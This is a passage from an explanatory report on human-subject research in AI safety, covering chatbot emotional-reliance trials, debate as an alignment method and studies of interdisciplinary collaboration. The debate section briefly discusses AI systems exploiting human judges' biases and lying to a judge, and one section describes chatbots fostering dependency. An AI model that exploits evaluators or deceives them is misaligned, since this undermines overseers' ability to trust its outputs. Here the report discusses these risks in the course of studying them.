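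For the second kind of question, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. On a service with 100 million weekly users, 0.15% would be 150,000 people. The estimate depends on a detector and, as with the threat detector described earlier, can be badly wrong when cases are rare. If OpenAI's detector caught every real case but also wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, a true share of 0.05% would appear as 0.15%. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

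### What happens to the users

A sign of attachment is not in itself a harm, and it takes an experiment, not a count of attached users, to show whether the chatbot caused the attachment. The largest experiment on this subject so far is reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford or the British government's AI Security Institute.

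Kirk and colleagues began with a steering vector, a machine-learning technique in which researchers add a list of numbers to a model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in one direction. Theirs controlled how hard the open model Llama 3.1 70B tried to form a relationship with the user, for example by showing emotion or claiming experiences of its own. By adding or subtracting different amounts of the vector, they produced five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm. They could then vary the warmth as a drug trial varies the dose.

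They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census, to the five versions. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or British politics. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

In the first conversation, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was four points. People with the warmer versions were about six points sadder when conversations ended, and more of them intended to seek AI companionship in future. Four weeks of use had no discernible effect on their wellbeing. The difference in emotional health between people with warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05.

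Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants into four groups by whether they came to like the chatbot more or less and to want it more or less. They reported that 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less, a pattern they consider an early signal of dependency. But if people's ratings had simply drifted at random, about a quarter would have landed in each group. The comparison between randomly assigned versions is better evidence. The pattern was roughly four percentage points more common among people given a warm version than among those given a cold one.

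There are now three figures for what sounds like the same problem:

| Figure | What it is a share of | How the cases were chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Replies that fell short of OpenAI's standard | Conversations that models were handling badly |
| 23.0% | People who wanted a chatbot more while liking it less | British adults whom researchers asked to chat every weekday |
| 0.15% | Weekly ChatGPT users with possible signs of heightened attachment | Ordinary use |

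A journalist could use any of these figures in a headline about emotional dependence, but converting one into another requires knowing how their definitions and populations differ.

The trial's result on wellbeing also leaves room for serious harm to a few people. Suppose a warm chatbot lowered the wellbeing of 0.15% of its users by one standard deviation. The average would fall by 0.0015 standard deviations, more than 30 times smaller than the margin of error. In a trial of 2,028 people, about three would be affected. This is plausible because intense emotional use seems to be concentrated. According to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, most ChatGPT conversations contain no signs of empathy, affection or support, and only a small group even of heavy users show high levels of them. Finding the people who are harmed requires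 something closer to a search than a comparison of averages.

A second experiment shows a different difficulty. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to one of three kinds of conversation. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for differences at the start. But the participants chose how long to talk, so growing loneliness may have led some people to talk more. Average loneliness also fell slightly over the study, but every group used a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether the fall came from ChatGPT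 or from the time of year.

Studies of established users have a problem with people dropping out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, for about a year. Sustained companionship with the characters predicted lower wellbeing, through less contact with people. Only 439 of the initial 1,182 users answered the second survey. The researchers used a statistical correction for this, but no correction can show for certain what happened to the other 63%.

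Some decisions about chatbots don't have to wait for better estimates of how they affect wellbeing. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether chatbots encourage one-sided attachment, reviews the mixed evidence on wellbeing and concludes that a chatbot which encourages people to avoid others is behaving badly whichever side is right. That is a good reason to change a chatbot's replies, since users would lose little, but a weak reason to ban companion chatbots for adults. A ban would also take away any benefits, so its value depends on how many people the chatbots help and how many they harm.

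### The case for social scientists

The idea that AI safety needs experiments on people is older than these studies. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, start from alignment, or making AI systems reliably do what people want. One approach is to ask people many thousands of times which of two answers is better, and train the system on their choices. But people have biases, lack knowledge and get tired of thinking, and a system trained on their judgements may learn to exploit these weaknesses.

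Irving and Askell were then working at OpenAI on a proposed remedy called debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that lying will lose, because the opponent can point out the lie. Whether this works depends partly on the judge. A good judge could reach answers she would not have found alone, but a biased one might choose whichever side matched her prejudices.

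In 2019 AI systems could not yet hold debates in which two of them argue before a human judge, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as the debaters. In one informal game, two people saw a picture of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was, with one of them lying. The judge could not see the picture, but each debater could reveal a single pixel at the end. The honest debater usually won, but the judge could spoil the game by demanding a quick list of details, because humans find it hard to lie fluently and a machine might not. In an early debate between experts in computer science, the judge believed the liar because she had misunderstood the question and the honest debater had not noticed. Irving and Askell concluded that they needed people who knew how to design experiments.

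In "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists", Irving and Askell made a narrower request than the title suggests. They wanted social scientists' skill in running experiments, but for an engineer's goal. Most social scientists, they wrote, want to understand people "in the wild". Alignment researchers want the best judgements that people can give, so they are free to train judges or drop those who do badly. A sociologist who discarded every respondent with poor judgement would ruin a survey. Irving and Askell acknowledged that science was still necessary to find out whether the training worked.

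When OpenAI announced the article, Irving and Askell wrote that the company was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists. They said they were also still meeting researchers at a Stanford centre for the behavioural sciences. OpenAI and a government institute took part in the recent trials of emotional reliance, which are closer to the "in the wild" research that the article set aside.

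### What exactly is the test measuring?

Hanna Wallach, whose 2018 essay spread the metaphor of the needle and the haystack, asks social scientists for something different. She and 19 co-authors, most of them at Microsoft Research, argue that evaluating generative AI is a problem of social-science measurement. Nobody can observe "reasoning" or "stereotyping" directly, and people disagree about what the words mean. Social scientists have faced the same problem with ideology and democracy for more than fifty years.

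Their framework has four levels, adapted from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The first is the background concept, which covers everything people might mean by a term. Researchers narrow this to an explicit definition, build instruments such as labelling rules or classifiers, and use them to produce measurements. To measure text that demeans social groups, for example, they might choose particular groups and define the concept as the presence of certain patterns, such as comparing a group to animals. They would decide who labels the text only after settling the definition. People from the groups concerned can argue about the definition without understanding the software, and might point out that the list of patterns omits slurs.

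Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Paid labellers for two popular tests of stereotyping received only a general definition, so each had to decide whether a true generalisation counts as a stereotype. Tests of arithmetic can go wrong too. Earlier researchers found that models' scores depended on how often particular numbers appeared in the training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning.

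These are failures of construct validity, and measures of emotional reliance can fail in the same way. An experiment by Kirk and colleagues suggests that a rating after one conversation overstates how much people will like a warm chatbot a month later, yet developers usually train models on ratings of single conversations. Experts can also disagree about what a good reply is. Pairs of clinicians who judged replies for OpenAI agreed 71–77% of the time. If half the replies were undesirable, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.4 to 0.5.

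### What researchers in the field say

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked AI safety and ethics researchers why so few of them study people directly. They surveyed 93 researchers, of whom 32 did technical work, 26 did sociotechnical work such as psychology and human-computer interaction, 25 worked in governance, and 10 worked in philosophy and ethics. They also interviewed 17 of them.

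Respondents rated how often they used various kinds of human research, from interviews to controlled experiments, and how much they would like to use them. In every group, ratings for desired use were higher than ratings for actual use for every kind of research. The gap probably overstates what they would do with more money, since they could say they wanted a study without giving anything up for it. Their only clear preference between kinds of study was for real settings over laboratories.

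Bo and colleagues then described four risks, including the loss of programming skills and human extinction, and asked researchers how useful particular methods would be for each. Sociotechnical researchers rated methods that study people 0.74 points higher than other methods on a five-point scale. Technical researchers also preferred methods that study people, but by 0.32 points less. The preference was also weaker for risks that seemed low or distant. Bo and colleagues suggested only four methods for each risk, so some of the difference may reflect opinions of those particular methods. Technical researchers also reported collaborating with other disciplines significantly less often than sociotechnical and governance researchers did.

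The survey then asked what had stood in the way of human research, on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Barrier | All | Technical | Sociotechnical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of funding | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Preference for existing data | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Effect on publication | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Effect on career | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

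Lack of time (not shown) was the largest barrier overall, at 2.6. Shortages of time, money and participants affected the groups about equally, but technical researchers were more often unsure how to do the work. The low scores for careers and publication are surprising, given the evidence that working across fields can hurt researchers professionally. One explanation is that people whose careers had suffered badly may have left before the survey. Some interviewees did describe career pressure. A doctoral student said she had to fit the work she cared about into what looked like an ordinary AI thesis, because her adviser only wanted better benchmark scores. A theoretical researcher avoided human studies for fear that colleagues would dismiss them as "woman" research.

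The survey is good evidence that the disagreement exists and of the reasons people give for it, but it cannot show what share of safety researchers hold any view. Bo and colleagues, who do human research themselves, recruited mainly through one conference on safe and ethical AI and their own networks. More than 90% of respondents worked in North America or Europe, and only seven worked in industry, where much of the most influential research takes place. People who agreed to an interview were probably friendlier to human research than average, so Bo and colleagues suspect that the real divide is wider.

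### Cost, speed and badly designed studies

After losing a grant, one interviewee could not run a study of how people interact with AI, which would have cost $300,000. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. These figures come from only two people and are probably near the extremes, but the gap is large enough to help explain the mismatch. A researcher with $1,000 can search for failures but cannot run a month-long trial.

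Wallach and colleagues answer a version of this objection. They say researchers can use their framework without talking to a social scientist, though talking to one is "probably a good idea" when the stakes are high. That is fair for defining concepts, since writing down what "emotional reliance" means takes an afternoon. But a clear definition doesn't show how many people it fits, and a study with 2,028 participants still needs funding. They also concede that getting the field to adopt the framework would take a lot of work, and that better measurements may not lead to better policy.

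Speed is a harder problem, because companies replace models within months, while a trial takes months to plan, run and analyse. Kirk and colleagues partly got round this by studying a quality that many models share. They had another language model rate the relationship-seeking behaviour of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. On their scale, 0 is the unaltered model and 1 is the warmest version, and they estimated that the median 2025 model was at about 0.28. The effects on attachment peaked near 0.5. A developer can therefore use the scale to estimate a new model's effects without a new trial, if warmth affects people in the same way whichever model produces it. Nobody has shown that it does, and the language model's ratings may also be inaccurate. Testing with simulated users would be faster still, but researchers would first have to check them against real ones.

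Some sceptics of research with human participants object to its quality. In the interviews by Bo and colleagues, a policy manager called existing experiments on people and AI "really methodologically poorly designed and not controlled", and a philosopher objected to the way researchers measure trust in AI. Both wanted better evidence from people, so their complaints support bringing in specialists in experiments. Bo and colleagues fear that conferences might instead require human participants, and that this would lead to "human-washing", their term for token studies done to meet the requirement. For example, a trial with 20 students and a vague questionnaire could make a benchmark look validated without showing how often people are harmed.

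## What goes on inside joint projects?

According to *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025), collaborations often fail because one side wants to understand how something works and the other wants to predict it accurately. For example, a program might predict rainfall very well only because it has learned the seasonal cycle in its training data.

Four groups of researchers have studied what happens inside joint projects by interviewing people who work on them or know their subject matter. Each group interviewed between 10 and 26 people, which is enough to show how a project goes wrong but not how often. In two of the studies, most of the domain researchers worked in medicine, not social science, but they had similar disagreements with methods researchers.

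### When the question changes halfway

*How Data Scientists Work Together With Domain Experts in Scientific Collaborations* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with 16 data scientists and six biomedical scientists in the United States about 26 projects. Most projects started with the same plan. The biomedical scientists would collect data and ask a question, the data scientists would turn that question into one a program could answer, and both would interpret the results.

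One team wanted to arrange treatment for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data scientists turned this into the task of predicting how long each patient would live. While they were deciding how to define mortality and handle missing records, the biomedical scientists began asking about the stages of the disease and the symptoms at each. A data scientist recalled being "lost in which model to build and which outcome we should focus on".

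Mao and colleagues analyse such cases using the idea of common ground, the knowledge that collaborators share. Content common ground is a shared understanding of the subject, including the research question. Process common ground is a shared understanding of how to work together, such as who makes decisions and how members tell each other that the question has changed. The sepsis team lost its content common ground and seems to have had too little process common ground to recover quickly.

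Mao and colleagues argue that breakdowns in content common ground can help scientific discovery, as long as process common ground keeps growing, whereas most advice on collaboration recommends building as much common ground as possible. At the start, nobody knows exactly what the data can show. One team began by asking what addiction is, but ended up comparing natural and synthetic drugs because of what its data recorded. Another set out to define and measure stress, then moved to monitoring stress related to disease, which a biomedical scientist called a much better question. If these teams had kept to their first agreement, they would have answered a question they later found less interesting. Groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows, so an early agreement can exclude something only one member has noticed.

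The evidence for this is thin. It rests on people's own opinion that the new question was better, and nobody compared these teams with similar ones that kept their original question. Mao and colleagues call the finding preliminary, and they recruited through their own contacts, who may have had better experiences than most. Changing the question also makes it harder for social scientists to test a hypothesis, because the data that suggested the new question can't provide a fair test of the answer. The team may need to collect more data.

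Contests avoid the confusion by fixing the question in advance. Organisers told Mao and colleagues that a panel of experts could spend months choosing a problem that mattered to biomedical scientists and that entrants could solve in time. But entrants then had little reason to question it. One organiser complained that everybody copied the leading solution and made small changes for a slight improvement.

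### Working for a client

Many methods researchers work for someone else instead of joining as equal partners. Kross and Guo (2021), in *Orienting, Framing, Bridging, Magic, and Counseling*, interviewed ten data scientists, half in universities or medical research centres and half in companies or government. Their clients were mostly executives, doctors and heads of laboratories. Kross and Guo divided the work into six stages:

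1. Groundwork: the data scientist earns the client's trust, often before there is a project.
2. Orienting: the data scientist finds out what the client has already decided.
3. Problem framing: they work out what the client really needs to know.
4. Bridging the gap: each teaches the other enough about their own field to have a useful conversation.
5. Magic: the data scientist cleans and analyses the data, mostly out of the client's sight.
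6. Counselling: the data scientist presents the results and helps the client cope with disappointing ones.

The last four stages repeat until the project ends, and the third and fourth usually happen together.

Problem framing matters even when a client wants a single number. One client wanted a hospital readmission rate but did not know what data was needed to calculate it. Suppose that 1,000 patients go home after treatment for heart failure. Within 30 days, 60 return with heart failure and 150 return for any reason. Within a year, 240 return with heart failure. The readmission rate could be 6%, 15% or 24%, and the data scientist can't choose among them without knowing how the client will use the rate. One interviewee asks clients to describe the tables they would like to see in the finished paper, which makes them decide early what they want to measure.

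Clients often call for help after they have chosen a technique or collected the data. One data scientist found that a client's finished experiment was confounded, meaning that its design mixed the effect of interest with something else. The client "went through the full seven stages of grief in that one hour".

Five of the ten interviewees, without prompting, used the word "magic" to describe how clients saw their work. One had spent two weeks cleaning free text and doubted that her business colleagues could say what she had been doing. Clients who don't see this work expect answers too quickly and give little credit for it. Clients' understanding of the work also matters for the science, because cleaning involves choices that can change a result, such as which records to drop. A biomedical scientist in Mao's study wanted a written record of every such choice and the alternatives in order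 to trust the interpretation.

A data scientist who provides a service to a client may find it hard to object. Some clients expected the analysis to confirm what they already believed. One data scientist interviewed by Kross and Guo said that clients sometimes want pushback, but that this is very difficult when the client is much more powerful. Others worried that clients would replace them if they delivered the wrong answer. Kross and Guo did not interview the clients, who might have had complaints too. Mao and colleagues warn that either side can end up as a mere consultant or implementer for the other, and a methods researcher who wants only data and labels from a sociologist is making the same mistake.

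### From struggling pupils to a yes-or-no label

A project can also lose its original purpose through a series of reasonable technical choices. For *Lost in Translation* (2022), researchers at Berkeley and Cornell interviewed 15 education experts, each about one of nine papers that applied machine learning to education. The papers had appeared at general AI and machine-learning conferences. Because the experts judged finished papers, the interviews show what a published task leaves out but not who made each choice or why.

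One paper aimed to identify secondary-school pupils at risk of poor academic performance. The table shows how the question changed. The last row describes a habit that the experts criticised across the papers.

| Choice | Question after the choice | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Educational goal | Which pupils are struggling, and what would help them? | |
| Measure | How will pupils do on a state test and a national test? | Whether they learned what their school taught |
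| Target | Will a pupil fall below a cut-off score? | How far below |
| Evaluation | How accurate are the predictions? | Whether anybody can help the pupils |

Using test scores to set a yes-or-no target, and judging predictions by accuracy, makes the problem easier for a methods researcher. The scores already exist, the target suits standard classifiers, and accuracy allows comparison with earlier papers. But one expert objected that a general standardised test measures the opportunities pupils have had more than their grasp of the curriculum. Reducing scores to a yes-or-no label also loses information. If the cut-off is 50 points, pupils who score 49 and 51 get different labels, though they probably need much the same help, while pupils who score 15 and 49 get the same one. A school that acts on the labels may concentrate on pupils just below the cut-off, because they are the easiest to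 move above it.

By the final step, the program can improve without helping any pupils. One professor described researchers working to raise a score from 61% to 62% when "nobody had anything to do that would actually help these people". Twelve of the 15 experts raised this gap between predicting and intervening. A risk score could also do harm if a teacher who learns that a pupil will probably not graduate decides to spend the time on somebody else. *Lost in Translation* cites studies in which help targeted by risk scores had no statistically significant effect, though the predictions might still be useful with a better form of help.

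Another paper shows how a stand-in can lead to a wrong conclusion about society. It described a program that predicted graduate admissions and gave no weight to applicants' gender or ethnicity, and concluded that admissions depended on academic merit. An expert pointed out that other variables can carry the same information. The zero weight on gender therefore means only that gender didn't improve the predictions once the program had the other variables. If an admissions committee favoured men, and men more often came from certain colleges, the program could reproduce that preference using the college alone.

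### Why projects stop before anyone uses them

Some of these problems appear only when someone tries to use the result. In 2025, Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers who build AI systems with charities, hospitals and public agencies. Their paper, *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2026), covers 38 projects, including five of the team's own, and cites an estimate that 72% of such projects never get beyond research and development. Only two of the 14 projects studied for *Come to us first* (2024) reached deployment, although many of the partner organisations had expected a working product.

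When one researcher went to discuss an AI system for wildlife conservation, a senior official loved the idea, but the rangers said they needed better shoes and better guns, because the poachers were better armed. Researchers can also lose interest in a system once they have enough for a paper, and the publishing rules described earlier encourage this. Partners notice, and one researcher said they expect academics to "just come and get a paper, and then you're gone".

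Other projects failed for reasons that had little to do with anybody's goals. One team spent about half a year finding out what data its partner had, then learned that the partner had never collected what the project needed. Another waited a year and a half for a hospital contact who had stopped answering emails, then found a different hospital and applied for a grant within three months. In a third, the researchers delivered the help themselves, and the partner could not have paid to continue it. Volunteers who had learned to use a system left, and so did the students who had built it.

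To tell these causes apart, we can ask whether a project would still have failed if everybody had wanted the same thing:

| What went wrong | Main cause | Would it still have failed with shared goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Rangers wanted equipment, not AI | Goals | Probably not |
| A cut-off score replaced the question of how to help pupils | Goals, and convenient data | Less likely |
| The partner had never collected the data | Access | Yes |
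| The partner could not pay to continue | Money | Yes |
| A data scientist was afraid to contradict a client | Power | Quite possibly |
| Nobody maintained the system after the paper came out | Goals and money | Often |

The last row is the hardest to classify because a researcher who wants publications has little reason to maintain a system, but wanting to maintain it is not enough. One interviewee's team gave conservation groups grants to hire maintenance staff, but this didn't work. The interviewee said a sophisticated system can need software contracts worth millions of dollars, which no university can take on.

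This suggests that different goals explain fewer failures than the story of the needle and the haystack might imply, though the interviews don't show what share of failures each cause explains. Majumdar and colleagues mostly interviewed experienced academics in rich countries, who may notice a partner's staff turnover more easily than their own lack of interest.

### The 2020 election study

In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began working with outside academics to study how the two platforms affected that year's US election. It was one of the largest joint projects on a societal question. Both sides included skilled social scientists who wanted to measure the same effects, and the most serious problems concerned access and power. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram* gives the number of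 academics as 17. Natalie Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker led them, on the recommendation of Gary King, who helped coin the haystack metaphor, and Nate Persily.

The project's ground rules appear in the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* and in one of its papers, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues. For that paper, the team removed political advertisements from some users' feeds for six weeks and found no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation or turnout.

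| Part of the study | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Questions and designs | The academics proposed them, and Meta could refuse only on legal, privacy or practical grounds |
| Data collection | Meta and NORC, a survey organisation |
| Turning raw platform data into variables | Meta wrote the code, and the academics reviewed and approved it |
| Analysis | Both teams, with the lead academics having the final say on the preregistered plan |
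| Text and publication | The academics wrote the papers with comments from Meta, and the lead academics had the final say |
| Research costs | Meta |

The academics took no money from Meta for the project, though six of those on the advertising paper disclosed that they had received research grants from the company.

The academics in the Meta 2020 US election project never held the raw data, although the Annenberg School called their access "no-strings-attached". Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who observed the project independently, described how this worked to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. The academics could check code and watch Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen. Normally, they would have had the data on their own computers. Handing over user data would have raised privacy problems,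 but the arrangement meant that the academics depended on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed.

Wagner observed 350 online meetings and conducted 41 interviews. He concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but that the project should not be a model for others because it had "independence by permission". He gave several examples:

- Some academics wanted to invent new versions of the feed and test whether they reduced polarisation. Meta would not allow this. The refusal is hard to reconcile with the agreed grounds, unless Meta regarded new engineering as impractical.
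- Meta told one team that it could not have data on who follows whom. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said that some network data would have been possible. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.
- Meta's researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, and told Wagner that they expected these to show the smallest effects. The experiments were also the quickest papers to complete, so the advice may have been innocent. But it delayed a broad description of political information on Facebook, whose lead author was an assistant professor who needed the paper for tenure.

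The academics could not control how Meta interpreted the results. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) said that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". Nick Clegg, a senior executive, presented the first four papers as further evidence that Meta's platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. The journal Science, which had published some of them, objected to this interpretation. Wagner agreed, and noted that an election campaign is probably the hardest time to find a reduction in polarisation.

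### The dispute over the news feed

The most serious challenge to the findings concerns an experiment by Andrew Guess and colleagues, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). From 24 September to 23 December 2020, some users saw posts in chronological order, while others kept the usual feed, ranked by Meta's algorithm. On Facebook, the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one.

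During the experiment, Meta made 63 emergency changes to the algorithm, many of them intended to slow the spread of false claims about the election. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Guess's paper didn't report these changes. Using another data set from Meta, they estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% between 3 November and early March. The experiment may therefore have compared the chronological feed with a version of the algorithm that showed unusually little news from untrustworthy sources.

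If the emergency changes cut the algorithmic feed's share of untrustworthy content by 24% for the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days and did not affect the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed's average share would have been about 87% of its normal level (0.44 × 1 + 0.56 × 0.76). With the chronological feed's share set at 100, the algorithmic feed's measured share was 59.1, so its normal share would be about 68 (59.1/0.87). The algorithm would then normally reduce untrustworthy content by roughly 32%, compared with the 41% the paper reported.

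The real adjustment could be larger or smaller. Bagchi and colleagues measured untrustworthy content differently from Guess's team, and they acknowledge that a surge of false claims after the election may have hidden part of the drop. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures*, reports that Meta ended some of the changes around the start of December and brought them back after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January. Jackson helped to write a leaked congressional memo that describes 12 of the 63 changes, but no full list with dates is public. Guess and colleagues stood by their results, and said they had always warned that the findings were more complicated than Meta suggested.

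Some critics thought the papers were too kind to Meta, but *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), a letter in Science, disputed one paper's conclusion that the algorithm increases the separation between liberals' and conservatives' news. The letter argued that the evidence did not show this for the sample as a whole.

Researchers were still arguing about control in 2025. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), who had both worked on the project, rejected a claim that it had given Meta control over the coding of variables, but agreed that companies have too much power over access to data. The critics answered in *Reply to González-Bailón et al* that relying on a platform's own classifiers and categories makes findings hard to replicate, and that none of the original papers had explicitly mentioned the emergency changes.

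The published rules support part of each side's case. The academics reviewed and approved the code that produced the variables, so Meta didn't have sole control. But they could not run that code on the raw data, and reviewing it would not reveal a change to the platform. The simplest check would be to repeat the experiment with the ordinary algorithm running, but Jackson found no similar partnership for the 2024 election.

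## What makes joint projects succeed or fail?

Interviews can show how a project went wrong, but researchers have to compare many projects, including uneventful ones, to find out which arrangements usually help. The best-known comparisons cover scientific teams of every kind, so they apply only indirectly to projects that bring together social scientists and machine-learning researchers.

### More disciplines or more universities?

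Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, compared 491 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. Their measures of success included new knowledge, new tools and the training of students. Projects tended to do better when the investigators divided responsibility for tasks and shared their knowledge with one another. Projects that involved more universities had less coordination and fewer good outcomes.

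Cummings and Kiesler then ran a mediation analysis to check whether poor coordination accounted for the weaker results of projects spread over several universities. If it did, projects that coordinated equally well would have similar results on average, however many universities were involved. In the 491 projects, poor coordination did account for the weaker results.

An earlier study by the same pair, *Collaborative Research Across Disciplinary and Organizational Boundaries* (2005), looked at disciplines and universities separately in 62 projects. Projects with lead investigators from many disciplines reported as many good outcomes as projects with few. Projects with lead investigators from many universities reported fewer, though meeting in person seemed to reduce the disadvantage somewhat. These results are evidence against blaming failed projects on a clash between fields. But a count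 of disciplines doesn't measure how far apart they are, so physics and engineering count the same as sociology and computer science. Leahey and colleagues found that mixing fields reduced scientists' output only when the fields were far apart.

A later study, *Group Heterogeneity Increases the Risks of Large Group Size* (Cummings, Kiesler and colleagues, 2013), found that disciplines can matter too. It counted the publications and citations of 549 research groups before their projects began and again five to nine years later. Larger groups produced more, but each extra member added less if the group spanned more disciplines or institutions. The researchers suggest that a mixture of people may work better in smaller, closer units.

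One reason is that the number of working relationships grows much faster than the group. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a team of five has 10 pairs and a team of 15 has 105. Cummings (2018), in *Science Policy Research Report*, imagines a funding official with $1.5 million left, enough for one team of 15 or three teams of five. Cummings expects the large team to publish more if its members can work fairly independently, and the three small teams to publish more if members have to combine their work closely. The political scientist and the doctoral student who were studying threats to senators have to combine their work closely, because every change to the classifier changes the estimate.

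### How far to trust the comparisons

Cummings sorted the published studies of team size by how well they could show cause and effect. Experiments would count as strong evidence, studies that follow teams over time with suitable controls as moderate, and one-off surveys as weak. No study of science teams counted as strong. Cummings rated the 2013 study moderate and both studies with Kiesler weak.

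The main problem is that nobody assigns scientists to projects at random. A team may recruit people from four universities because its question is unusually hard, and that difficulty may then cause the poor results. Coordination has the same problem, since investigators have more to tell one another when their project is going well. The mediation analysis therefore can't show that extra meetings would have rescued a failing project.

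Funders also influence which projects researchers can study. Cummings and Kiesler reported in 2008 that, among proposals reviewers had rated equally before the panel met, those that won funding had more members and more universities. If panels were impressed by size, they may have held some projects with many universities to a lower standard, which would explain part of those projects' weaker results.

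Many larger studies sample published papers and treat the authors as the team, which leaves out every team that published nothing. Suppose 100 mixed teams and 100 single-field teams start work. Forty mixed teams each publish a paper that gets 30 citations, and 60 single-field teams each publish a paper that gets 22. A study of the papers would find that mixed teams receive 36% more citations per paper. But averaged over all the teams that started, mixed teams receive 12 citations and single-field teams receive 13.2.

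The number of authors on a paper can also differ from the size of the team. Cummings describes a hypothetical paper with five authors whose team had nine members in all, because people left and others joined at each stage.

Citations are an even weaker guide to whether a team answered a question about society. Researchers cite papers they criticise as well as papers they rely on, so the experiment on Facebook's news feed gained citations from the dispute over the platform's emergency changes. A paper that overstates the frequency of threats by a factor of six could be cited for years by people who only want its classifier. Cummings notes that studies tend to use publications, patents and citations because they are easy to count and compare. These measures would therefore better suit a methods researcher who wants others to adopt a technique than a domain researcher who wants the right answer.

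Small studies that ask people how their team worked mostly find that larger teams coordinate less well, but large studies that count output find that larger teams produce more. In Cummings's review, the largest study of how teams worked covered 491 teams, while the largest study of output covered 32.5 million papers. So researchers know least about how teams work together, which is the part of a project that members could most easily change.

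Cummings proposes an experiment to improve the evidence. An agency could randomly assign proposals to panels that either do or do not judge the applicants' plans for combining their work, then see which funded teams do better. This would be a good test of a funding rule, as long as the agency measured more than the number of papers.

### What the National Academies concluded

The US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, have reviewed this research twice. The National Research Council's *Enhancing the Effectiveness of Team Science* (2015) identified seven features that can help a science team but also make it harder to run. They include members with varied training, a need to combine their knowledge deeply, and goals that don't match across groups. All three are common in joint work between social scientists and machine-learning researchers.

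The 2015 committee made nine recommendations, including that funders require collaboration plans, universities develop rules for crediting joint work, and specialists adapt training that had worked for teams outside science. It also advised leaders of scattered teams to build a common vocabulary and to consider giving each site some tasks it could do semi-independently, which would reduce the burden of constant messages.

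Ten years later, a new National Academies committee reviewed progress in *The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025). More universities were offering training, and more funders were asking applicants to explain who would do what. But the committee acknowledged an "unfortunate scarcity of mid- to large-scale research on science teams" and wrote that much of the support for recommended practices "remains anecdotal or correlational".

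The committee said there was little research on scientific teams because money was short and whole teams were hard to recruit. Scientists are also busy, and some may doubt that surveys and interviews are valid ways to study them. If so, the same doubt that Wallach heard in the question "how is that even research?" makes it harder to study how to overcome it.

The committee was more optimistic in its introduction, calling teams that cross disciplines, organisations or distances "particularly effective". That is hard to reconcile with the studies by Cummings and Kiesler. This may be partly because studies of published papers leave out projects that collapsed. Results also depend on which kind of success is measured. Among 1,493 teams in a 2015 study that Cummings reviews, those with more varied expertise produced more novel papers but were no more likely to write one of the most-cited 1%.

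Research on other organisations is somewhat encouraging. A 2011 meta-analysis cited by the National Academies committee found that teams with people from different functions, such as marketing and finance, consistently performed better. Combining academic fields is fairly similar, but colleagues in one company usually answer to the same managers, while a sociologist and a computer scientist answer to different departments.

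### Eight remedies, graded

Advice on joint projects tends to repeat the same remedies. The table grades the evidence for each one. "Fair" means the evidence comes from controlled or pooled studies, usually of teams outside science. "Weak" means it comes from case studies, surveys, or comparisons of people who chose to take part.

| Remedy | Support | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Written collaboration plan | Fair | Studies of student and other non-scientific teams |
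| Training in teamwork | Weak | Surveys before and after workshops |
| Shared vocabulary | Weak | Case studies and expert advice |
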